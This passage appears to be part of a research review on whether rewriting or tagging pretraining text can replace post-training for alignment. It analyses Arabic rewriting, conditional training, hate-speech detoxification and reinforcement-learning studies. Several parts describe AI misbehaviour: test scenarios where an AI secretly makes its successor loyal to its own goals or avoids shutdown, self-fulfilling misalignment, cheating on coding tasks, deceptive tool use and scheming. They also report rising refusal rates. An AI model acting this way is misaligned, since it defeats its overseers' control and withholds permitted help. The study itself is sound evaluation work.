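Liang and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already pretrained on ordinary text. They trained it on another 100 billion tokens of mixed text, mathematics and code, and then on the 10 billion rewritten tokens. The original Llama-3-8B served as the control. They used the same 50,000 Arabic examples for SFT on both models, then trained a copy of each with DPO on an Arabic preference dataset.

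All four models were then tested on three benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. ArabicMMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and EXAMS has questions from high-school examinations. ACVA has about 9,000 true-or-false questions on Arab culture and values, which were generated by GPT-3.5, according to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024). Liang and colleagues report ACVA twice, in a "clean" version and an "all" version, so it makes up half of the average. The last column below applies the interaction formula from the first section to their scores.

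| | SFT | SFT + DPO | Rewriting + SFT | Rewriting + SFT + DPO | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 41.65 | 39.78 | 41.13 | 39.58 | +0.32 |
| EXAMS | 39.84 | 38.56 | 41.73 | 39.00 | −1.45 |
| ACVA, clean | 55.56 | 60.11 | 66.64 | 68.24 | −2.95 |
| ACVA, all | 57.10 | 61.53 | 66.96 | 66.01 | −5.38 |
| Average | 48.54 | 50.00 | 54.12 | 53.21 | −2.37 |

On average, the model with rewritten text leads by 5.58 points without DPO and by 3.21 with it. DPO adds 1.46 points to the control and takes 0.91 away from the other model. The interaction is

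$$I = 53.21 - 54.12 - 50.00 + 48.54 = -2.37.$$

Higher scores are better here, so a negative interaction means that the methods overlap (with attack success rates, a positive one did). If the effects had added, the model with both would have scored 55.58, but it did slightly worse than the model with rewriting alone. Switching to log-odds, where the idealised theory predicts additivity, cannot remove this interaction, because DPO helps without rewriting and hurts with it, and changing the scale does not change the direction of either effect.

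The tests contribute very unequally to the average. Without DPO, about 94% of the gain from rewriting came from ACVA, where scores rose by 11.08 and 9.86 points on the two versions. DPO raised the control's ACVA scores by about 4.5 points on each version. With rewritten text, it raised the score on the clean version by only 1.60 points and lowered the score on the full version by 0.95. Rewriting and DPO therefore both improved mainly ACVA. On EXAMS, rewriting raised the score by 1.89 points without DPO and 0.44 with it.

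The effects of rewriting and DPO are close to additive only on ArabicMMLU, where both are negative. Rewriting lowered the score by half a point or less, and DPO lowered it by 1.87 points in the control and 1.55 in the model trained on rewritten data. DPO also lowered EXAMS scores in both models, so rewriting did not prevent DPO from harming exam performance.

With about 9,000 questions and scores near 60%, each score on the full ACVA has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the interaction has a standard error of about one point. The choice of questions alone is therefore unlikely to explain the −5.38, although it could easily explain the +0.32 on ArabicMMLU. However, Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and training with another random seed might change the scores by more than the sampling error.

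### What produced the difference

The largest problem with the comparison is that the "rewritten" model first trained on 100 billion additional tokens that the other model did not receive. About 38 billion of these came from ArabicText2022, the corpus from which the researchers drew the text to rewrite. The model's score therefore reflects the extra Arabic text as well as the rewritten text, and the interaction describes how DPO combines with both together. A fair control would have received the same 100 billion tokens followed by 10 billion tokens in their original wording. Because the model trained on the original corpus first, the experiment also did not test the stated aim of native alignment, which is to keep unwanted content out from the start.

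Part of the difference on ACVA may reflect the ability to answer in the right form more than knowledge of culture. Guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, and the control scored only 55.56 and 57.10 after SFT. Before SFT, with worked examples in the prompt, the same Llama-3-8B had scored 77.49 and 76.68. The model trained on rewritten text led by only 2.68 and 1.69 points in that earlier test, compared with about 10 points in the two-by-two table. The extra Arabic training probably made it easier for the model to answer without examples. If DPO gave the control some of the same help, that would explain why the effects of the two methods overlap, and the overlap would have little to do with values.

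The scores of the group's released chat model also suggest that SFT in this experiment brought out only part of the models' knowledge. The model card for *AceGPT-v2-8B-Chat*, which the group released under the name FreedomIntelligence, reports 62.21 on ArabicMMLU and 76.54 on the clean ACVA. The best scores from any of the four experimental models were 41.65 and 68.24. The testing conditions may differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the same interaction would appear in a well-tuned assistant.

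None of these tests measures harmful behaviour. AraTrust, which covers ethics, safety, privacy and offensive or illegal content, would have come closest, but Liang and colleagues used it on their base models and left it out of the two-by-two comparison. Among the base models, the whole training package raised AraTrust scores from 54.98 to 55.94 at 8 billion parameters and from 60.54 to 63.41 at 70 billion. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) criticises the cultural benchmark ACVA for treating Arab culture as uniform.

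Liang and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the datasets for rewriting and DPO differ greatly in size and because the methods work at different stages. The second reason is really an argument for compatibility. Liang and colleagues also assume that the methods are orthogonal instead of inferring it from the scores. The results support compatibility, since the model with both methods works and beats the one with DPO alone. They also count against additivity, as far as a single run can. They do not test complementarity.

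### Original text, rewritten text, or both

A separate experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on 12 billion tokens of original text, a second on 12 billion tokens of rewritten text, and a third on the original text followed by the rewritten text. All three then received the same SFT on 50,000 examples.

For the test they used BeaverTails, a set of 700 prompts designed to provoke offensive answers. A translation service put the prompts into Arabic, and one of the researchers, a native speaker, checked them. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on original text, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety in the second case. Liang and colleagues define the score as

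$$\omega = \frac{N_w - N_l}{N_w + N_l + N_e},$$

where $N_w$, $N_l$ and $N_e$ are the numbers of wins, losses and draws. A score of zero means that the two models did equally well.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| Rewritten text only | +2.6% | +7.0% |
| Original, then rewritten text | +2.7% | +7.7% |

The +2.6% gain in harmlessness amounts to about 18 more wins than losses on 700 prompts. If every comparison had a winner, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, which is larger than the gain. Draws reduce the standard error, but nearly nine in ten comparisons would have to be draws for the gain to reach two standard errors, and GPT-4 had instructions to avoid draws. This gain could therefore be due to chance. The improvement in helpfulness is more believable, and one would expect it from a rewriting prompt that mostly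 asks for clean, fluent Arabic.

Liang and colleagues infer from the last row that original and rewritten text complement each other. But the last two rows differ by only about one prompt for harmlessness and five for helpfulness, far too little to support that. The model in the last row also trained on twice as many tokens, so they would have needed a fourth model, trained on 24 billion tokens of one kind of text, to test whether the mixture helps.

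In this experiment, GPT-4 both wrote the examples that taught the small model to rewrite and judged the final answers. The name of the SFT dataset, Alpaca-Arabic-GPT4, suggests that it wrote the example answers too. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4 scoring text like its own more highly, which is a separate effect from the way rewritten text can pass on the post-training of the model that produced it. Human judges would have helped to settle whether GPT-4's scoring was biased in this way.

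The paper also reports a much larger gain in harmlessness. Before SFT, the model trained on both kinds of text scored 61.6% relative to ChatGPT-4o, compared with 51.2% for the unmodified Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained on the 24 billion extra tokens. These scores are on a different scale from those in the table, so one gain cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the small difference in the better-matched test suggests that much of the 10.4-point lead came from extra Arabic training or was lost during SFT.

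### More rewritten text, and ordinary cleaning

Rewriting a whole pretraining corpus would cost far more than rewriting a sample, so Liang and colleagues tested whether the benefit levels off. Before SFT, they further trained the model that had seen 12 billion original tokens on between 4.5 and 12 billion rewritten tokens. Harmlessness rose slowly as the amount of rewritten data grew. Helpfulness rose faster and was still accelerating at the upper end.

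This does not yet justify rewriting more of a corpus. Every model with more rewritten text also had more training in total, and no model was trained on the same number of extra tokens from the original text. Llama-3-8B started out weaker in Arabic than in English, so any decent Arabic text might have made its answers more helpful. A developer with a fixed training budget needs to know what happens when rewritten text replaces original text, but the experiment with 12 billion tokens of each tests this at only one size.

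The comparison with data cleaning was much smaller and in English. GPT-4 rewrote 4,300 samples from RefinedWeb, a filtered and deduplicated web corpus. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the pairs of original and rewritten text then rewrote another 14,600 samples. Liang and colleagues continued the pretraining of the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5-0.5B on either the cleaned or the rewritten samples. Its average score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, was 18.32% before the extra training, 27.71% after training on cleaned text and 30.73% after training on rewritten text.

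They conclude that native alignment provides higher-quality data than traditional cleaning and transfers well to other languages. A gain of three points is weak evidence for that. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. The starting model scored below that, with only 12.86% on science and mathematics questions. A score so far below chance usually means that a model fails to give its answer in a form the scorer accepts. Training on either kind of text probably fixed some of that problem, and 14,600 documents are unlikely to have taught the model many new facts.

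More importantly, MMLU tests knowledge, so the result does not show whether rewriting improves values. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to more readable and concise text, which a good copy editor would also produce. To separate alignment from copy-editing, they would need a rewriter that corrects grammar and removes advertisements but leaves insults and stereotypes in place, and none of their experiments includes one. Without that test, even in a clean comparison of original and rewritten text, any difference could come mainly from the copy-editing.

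### Later work on Arabic models

No one seems to have directly replicated the two-by-two comparison, although the materials are available. FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2* (2024), the project's code repository, links to the models, the GPT-4 examples, the rewritten corpus and the Arabic version of BeaverTails. The group warns there that it has not run an exhaustive safety check. The paper's claim to the best open Arabic model is out of date. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard, ranked a general multilingual model, Qwen3 235B, first among models with public weights. A better-controlled design is available only in English, where Tice and colleagues later gave identical SFT and DPO to four models with different pretraining data.

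*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that ACVA scores predict how a model treats its users. Native Arabic speakers from five countries rated six models' answers to 1,623 culturally sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-focused model, tied at about 3.8. Raters faulted Gemini mostly for secular framing and excessive neutrality, and Fanar for errors such as misquoted scripture. One of Liang and colleagues' rewriting rules was to avoid taking sides in controversies. That rule could teach a model the neutrality these raters disliked if it were applied to matters that Arabic speakers consider settled.

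The same study found that SFT can undo cultural alignment. When Altinisik and colleagues replaced culturally aware instruction data with a culture-neutral set, every base model's answers became less appropriate, and the Arabic-focused model's declined most. They did not test rewritten text, but Arabic pretraining alone evidently did not guarantee culturally appropriate answers after SFT. Adding one sentence of cultural instruction to the prompt raised Gemini's score from 3.84 to 4.57, above every Arabic-focused model. At least for the tone of answers, prompting can compete with rewriting billions of tokens and takes far less compute.

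Safety needs a separate test because the six models' general safety scores, all above 89%, correlated negatively with their cultural ratings. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-focused models, measures refusals directly and finds that every model in the family refused more than 92% of the harmful Arabic prompts in a set called AraSafe. Liang and colleagues' four models have no comparable figures, so their experiment does not show whether rewriting, DPO or the two together would make an Arabic assistant refuse more harmful requests.

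## Experiments on whether one method can replace another

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues found that models learned to avoid unwanted text better when pretraining used preference scores from the start than when it used them only near the end. This is fairly direct evidence that work on the training text can replace some later fine-tuning, but the models were tiny and the published comparison did not include RLHF. Among later experiments, a 2026 test of rewritten text had no preference-trained model for comparison, and OpenAI researchers who got broad improvements from reinforcement learning did not vary the pretraining data.

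### Five ways to use preference scores in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues use an automatic scorer that gives a reward $R(x^i)$ to each segment $x^i$ of a document, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. They compare ordinary pretraining with five ways of using these scores.

Filtering drops every document whose average reward falls below a threshold $t$, then repeats the remaining documents until the model has trained on the full number of tokens.

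Conditional training is a form of tagging. It puts a marker $c^i$ before each segment, which means "good" if the reward is at least $t$ and "bad" otherwise. With capitals standing for the two markers, the forum post about well water might become: GOOD Boiling well water does not remove nitrate. BAD The vermin uphill should be run off their land. For a document with $n$ segments, training then maximises

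$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i})\Big].$$

The first term teaches the model to predict which marker comes next, and the second teaches it what text follows each marker. To generate text, the researchers start with the good marker and then set the probability of both markers to zero, so the model cannot switch to "bad" halfway through. The toxicity threshold was strict at 0.00056, apparently a classifier probability, so even a fairly mild sentence could get the bad marker.

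Unlikelihood training maximises $\log \pi_\theta$ as usual for tokens in good segments, but maximises $\log(1 - \pi_\theta)$ in bad segments to lower the probability of each token.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each segment by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$. With unlimited data, the best model would give each segment a probability proportional to its frequency in the corpus times $\exp(R/\beta)$. This has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with the corpus in place of the reference model. Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but it first subtracts the model's estimate of the reward at that point from the actual reward.

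Neither weighted method did much better than ordinary pretraining, probably because the weights reduced the influence of toxic text too little. The toxicity reward runs from −1 to 0, and the best $\beta$ the researchers found was 1, so under reward-weighted regression even the most toxic sentence kept $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its normal weight.

### What conditional training achieved

The experiments covered three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. The scorers were a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, a personal-data detector and a style checker. Despite the paper's title, only the toxicity classifier learned from people's judgements of what is offensive. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

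Korbak and colleagues then sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second on every task, but it reduced general ability the most on two of them, personal information and code. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding but did worse at writing working programs. These results favour conditional training over filtering, at least when the operator controls how the model generates text.

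The advantage mostly held under adversarial prompting. InstructGPT generated ten rounds of prompts designed to elicit bad output from each model, using its most successful earlier prompts as examples. Average scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary pretraining. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. For personal information, however, the most effective prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058) than against the ordinary one (0.036). Scores were still worsening for all the models after ten rounds.

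### The comparison with fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether introducing the scores later in training would work as well as using them from the start. They took ordinary models partway through pretraining, after 1.66 billion or 2.97 billion tokens, and trained them on the remaining text with each of the five objectives. Every model therefore saw the same text in the same order, and the runs differed in when training began to use the scores. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each task and objective.

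Training with scores throughout gave the best results on all three tasks. On personal information it reached 0.0013, where lower is better, compared with 0.0018 for models that received scores for the last half of training and 0.0023 for those that received them for about the last tenth. (The text gives 3.3 billion tokens for this last run, evidently a slip for about 0.3 billion.) Korbak and colleagues call pretraining with scores two to three times more effective than this shortest run, but the two printed results differ only by a factor of 1.8. The gap was clearer under attack, where the model trained with scores throughout took ten rounds to reach the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

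But the design cannot separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback. One model was trained on 3.32 billion scored tokens, and the others on half or about a tenth as many. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. To isolate timing, they could have scored only the first half of the text for one model and only the second half for another. Conditional fine-tuning also had to introduce two markers the model had never seen, and both alignment and general ability dropped for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

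The fine-tuning was not RLHF as developers now practise it. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, and they give no scores for it. Its failure may have more to do with how they tuned it, or with the size of the models, than with RLHF itself. Ouyang and colleagues began RLHF with a model that could already follow instructions, whereas Korbak and colleagues' models could only continue text. The comparison did favour fine-tuning in one respect, because fine-tuning received 10% or 50% of the token budget, while the instruction-tuning work that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.2% and 1.6%.

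It is also unclear how the result scales. The models in the Arabic two-by-two comparison were about 65 times larger. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2, a much larger model, got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining text, so tagging probably works at scale. The PaLM 2 result does not show how large tagging's advantage over modern post-training would be.

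### Rewriting hate speech

Conditional training still teaches the model to write abuse after the marker for bad text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the abuse by rewriting it. They start with a public collection of hateful statements and instruct a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to turn each one into acceptable text.

Their pipeline has no separate step that marks abusive spans in the original. It looks for abusive tokens while the new version is being written, by comparing the rewriter's predictions with those of a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the hate speech. A token that the smaller model finds much more likely than the rewriter does is probably part of the abuse. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The strength of the correction is

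$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}.$$

If $\delta = 1$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.41. The pipeline selects up to 41% of the vocabulary, choosing the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most compared with the rewriter. For each selected token $i$, it changes the rewriter's raw score $s_i$ to

$$s_i' = s_i - \alpha\,\lvert s_i^{\text{toxic}}\rvert,$$

where $s_i^{\text{toxic}}$ is the raw score from the hate-speech model. When the two models nearly agree, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the rewriter works almost undisturbed.

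The pipeline writes 18 versions of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness, and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\text{Score}(a,y) = \lambda\,(1 - t(y)) + (1-\lambda)\,s(a,y).$$

Here $a$ is the original text, $y$ is the new version, $t(y)$ is its toxicity according to Detoxify, and $s(a,y)$ is the similarity in meaning according to an embedding model, which turns texts into comparable lists of numbers. In the main experiment $\lambda$ was 0.5. A version with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.80 would score 0.89, higher than one with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.95, which would score about 0.83.

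A polite version of a hateful claim can score well on both measures. In one published example, the pipeline replaced an antisemitic slur with "the Jews" but kept the claim that they had taken control. In another, an obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me", which reverses its meaning. Source texts like these often contain little to preserve except the hostility. The forum post on well water would better test whether this kind of rewriting can keep knowledge and remove abuse.

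### What fine-tuning on the rewritten text showed

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models on a sample of the rewritten texts. They gave the models hateful or biased statements from ToxiGen, a public dataset, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which Detoxify scores at least one of the 25 continuations above 0.5. The table gives results for the categories of hate that the fine-tuning covered. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the output, and a higher value usually means less fluent text.

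| | Toxicity probability, unmodified | Best rival method | Fine-tuned on rewritten text | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

The abstract gives the GPT2-XL result as a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 was the score of the two best rival methods, and the unmodified model scored 0.54. GPT2-XL's score also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 for hate about disability, which the fine-tuning had not covered. But the output became less fluent and less varied, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's continuations fell by about half.

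Shao and colleagues compared rewriting with LM-Steer, which changes the model's word embeddings, DExperts, which combines the predictions of several models during generation, and UniDetox, which fine-tunes on a small synthetic dataset. They did not test instruction tuning, DPO or RLHF, although they list RLHF among the existing ways to reduce toxicity. Their experiment therefore cannot show that rewriting matches or outperforms preference training.

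Another useful test would have been to fine-tune a model on ordinary polite text of the same length, to show how much of the gain depends on rewriting abusive text in particular. Other results partly answer this question. When the rewriter had the written instruction but not the token correction, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only from 0.54 to 0.48, so not every rewritten text helps much. With LLaMA2-7B, the instruction alone lowered it to 0.25, and an older contrastive method lowered it to 0.15, slightly below the new pipeline's 0.16.

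A larger problem is that nobody pretrained a model on the rewritten text. The fine-tuning used 640 texts of at most 256 tokens each, or about 164,000 tokens at most. The four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text, including abuse, so the fine-tuning was post-training in its timing. If a few hundred texts can suppress so much toxic output, that could even be evidence that a small amount of later training works. Shao and colleagues expect that developers could pretrain on such a corpus and save on alignment afterwards, but they measured neither the effect on pretraining nor the savings.

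### How far reinforcement learning generalises

Rewriting a corpus is less attractive if a little post-training can improve behaviour in situations the training never covered. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested how well such training generalises in experiments at OpenAI, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write realistic conversations, each designed to test one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of twelve domains, such as medicine or engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and most of them are busy. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet and includes a way to undo any change.

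The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the baseline on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations about the traits. They then tested both models on 53 evaluations developed independently of the new dataset, on subjects such as deception, medical advice and cheating at coding tasks.

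The model trained on traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple testing, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, the average gain was only 3.6 points, so artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit in everyday use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model in which the added 5% of data consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added data concerned code. When they instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations. The training evidently changed something more general than the model's answers on the topics it covered.

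In another run, the researchers kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the original rewards improved on seven. The choice of conversations alone therefore did not produce the gains. This result is not evidence against data rewriting, because these conversations served only as prompts, whereas a model imitates its pretraining text.

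More frequent refusals account for part of the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, they still found an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 evaluations. But seven of these test the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 is about 0.061. The gain is practically zero on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning.

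The trained model was also harder to prompt into bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Its performance also declined less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The comparison model in that test had no reinforcement learning, however, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

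These results show that preference-like feedback can generalise widely without any change to the corpus, but not that such changes are unnecessary. On one test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, which leaves much for other methods to reduce. Because all the models had the same pretraining, the experiment did not test whether a rewritten corpus would have produced the same gains or added to them.

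### What a fair test would hold equal

To show that rewriting can replace preference training, researchers would have to control the feedback, the computation, the model's general ability and the behaviour they measure. The experiments above control only some of these.

| | Scores throughout or only at the end | Rewritten hate speech or other detoxification | Trait rewards or standard rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
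| Feedback | Same scorer, different amounts | Different sources | Different by design |
| Computation | Same training tokens, unequal scoring | Rewriting cost not included | Same |
| General ability | Measured, not matched | Measured, not matched | Measured, no loss found |
| Measured behaviour | Same | Same | Same |
| Pretraining text | Scored from the start in one arm | Unchanged | Unchanged |

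A label on a sentence and a ranking of two answers contain different information, so equal feedback does not require equal numbers of labels. A cleaner design would train one scorer on a single set of human judgements and use it in both arms, so that both draw on the same evidence about what people want. In one arm, the scorer would guide the rewriting or tagging of the pretraining text. In the other, it would serve as the reward model for RLHF on a model pretrained on the original text.

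An experiment's compute budget should include preparing the text. In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the classifier was as large as the language model. Running a model over text takes roughly a third as much compute as training it on that text, so scoring the corpus added about a third to the pretraining compute. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the same classifier would add only about half a percent. Generating new text takes far more compute than scoring it, and in the Arabic experiment rewriting used about twice as much GPU time as training. Developers can train several models on the same prepared corpus, so researchers should report the result both with the preparation compute divided among those models and with all of it counted toward one.

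The models being compared should have similar general ability, because a model that produces short, dull or garbled text can seem harmless. One way to ensure this is to run each method at several strengths and compare harm rates at the same level of ability. The outputs should also be graded by people, or by a classifier that neither arm used in training. Korbak and colleagues graded toxicity with Detoxify, as did Shao and colleagues, and both groups had also used it to score or select their training text. Their models may therefore have partly learned to produce toxic text that Detoxify misses.

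To test whether one method can replace the other, researchers would have to choose in advance how much worse the replacement may be, because failing to find a significant difference would not prove that it can. Suppose both methods have a true attack success rate of 10%, and researchers want to rule out rewriting being more than two percentage points worse. With a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the replacement and an 80% chance of correctly accepting it, they would need about 2,800 independent prompts per model, compared with the 700 used in the Arabic test of harmlessness. This estimate doesn't allow for differences between training runs.

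Even a successful test of this kind would cover only preference training for harmlessness, leaving open whether rewriting can also teach a model to follow instructions and keep to its turn in a conversation, as SFT does. Korbak and colleagues measured how their models continue text, and all four models in the Arabic comparison received SFT. Shao and colleagues searched their fine-tuned GPT2-XL's output for stock refusals, found none, and counted this as a sign of quality. But an assistant should be able to disagree, and in their published examples the fine-tuned models mostly go along, in milder language, with a bigoted statement about women who sleep with trans women.

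A corpus could teach some of these skills if the rewriter turned enough web pages into dialogues between a user and an assistant, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful material. But a developer who used such dialogues to teach instruction following would still be training on example answers, only at an earlier stage.

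## Whether the effect of pretraining data survives later training

There is little point in improving pretraining text if SFT and preference training erase its effect. To test this, researchers change the text, give every version of the model the same later training, and measure how much of the difference remains. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI systems still improved a model's choices after SFT and DPO. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found a benefit that lasted through reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), good and bad documents led to clearly different behaviour in a reasoning model only on questions that resembled the documents. These experiments mostly added or removed text about AI rather than rewriting a web corpus, so their evidence about rewriting is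 indirect.

Let $p_0$ be the rate of bad behaviour in a model trained on ordinary text and $p_1$ the rate in one trained on changed text, both before the later training. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the two rates afterwards. Measured in log-odds, the share of the effect that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(q_0) - \operatorname{logit}(q_1)}{\operatorname{logit}(p_0) - \operatorname{logit}(p_1)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

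If $\rho$ is 1, the odds ratio between the models has not changed, as the idealised theory predicts for preference training. If $\rho$ is 0, the later training has made the models alike. A high $\rho$ can also mean that the later training was unrelated to the behaviour being measured. The prompts must match before and after the later training, because a new prompt can change the rates by itself.

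### Four corpora with different text about AI

The web contains many stories and articles about dangerous AI. A model trained on them learns what an "AI" tends to do, and developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant. It may then behave like the AIs it has read about, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. To test for this, they compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The first corpus was unfiltered. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were unfiltered but also contained synthetic documents, about AI systems that misbehave in the third and about AI systems that behave well in the fourth. A full training run cost about $35,000, and they did only one for each corpus.

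The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers averaged each model's answers over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

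Most of these questions were also used to build the synthetic documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the good option, and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

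Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad option on 45% of the article questions. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the rate was 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% with filtering, 6% with documents about good behaviour and 40% with documents about bad behaviour. Adding documents about good behaviour therefore worked much better than filtering. Doing both lowered the rate on article questions to 4%, but most of that extra improvement disappeared after post-training.

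### What remained after SFT and DPO

All four models then went through SFT on about 2.15 million conversations from the Olmo 3 project, followed by DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, of which about 26,000 were about safety. Tice and colleagues emphasise the results they got when the system prompt called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". With that prompt, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time.

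These figures should not be compared directly with the earlier 45% and 9%, because in the prompt used before post-training, the researchers told the model only that it was an AI. They also tested the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is a better match. The table gives rates on the article questions, and the log-odds column compares the two measurements with matching prompts.

| | Before post-training | After, "AI assistant" | Change in log-odds | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
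|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | −0.15 | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | +0.02 | 27.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | −1.04 | 20.9% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | +0.33 | 9.3% |

With matching prompts, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than four points. Adding "helpful, honest, and harmless" to the prompt lowered it by another 7.5 points. The good examples still made a difference of nearly 29 points after post-training, down from 36.

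The log-odds prediction fails here. The idealised preference training described earlier would shift all four models' log-odds by the same amount, but the actual shifts range from −1.04 to +0.33. The earlier worked example assumed a shift of −2 and predicted 10.0% for the unfiltered model and 1.3% for the one with good examples, but they reached 41.0% and 12.4%. Using the unfiltered model's actual shift of −0.15 still gives only 8.0% for the model with good examples, below the observed 12.4%.

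The odds ratio between those two models fell from 8.0 to 4.9, so $\rho$ is 0.77. For the textbook questions, $\rho$ is 0.76. By this measure, post-training removed about a quarter of the benefit. The change on the article questions is about two and a half times its standard error, but that error reflects only differences in prompt wording, and another training run might give a different figure.

SFT is one likely reason for the failure, since it could have made the models more alike before DPO began. There are no rates for the models after SFT but before DPO, so the effect of SFT cannot be separated from that of DPO.

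The model trained on bad examples started out worst but ended up better than the unfiltered model under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions, which convergence cannot explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that many examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only during midtraining or just after it, the models ended up worse than the unfiltered one, at 47% and 48% with the "AI assistant" prompt. The model that had bad examples throughout also improved sharply early in midtraining, while still training on them, and the researchers have no clear explanation. There was only one run, so this could be peculiar to that model.

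### Adding the documents late, and the cost in ability

Adding documents to a finished base model would be much cheaper for developers than repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues therefore tried adding about 500 million tokens of good examples only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it. Models given good examples from the start received about 5.5 billion tokens of them. The table again uses the article questions and the "AI assistant" prompt.

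| Good examples added | Before post-training | After post-training | Odds ratio to unfiltered model, before → after | $\rho$ |
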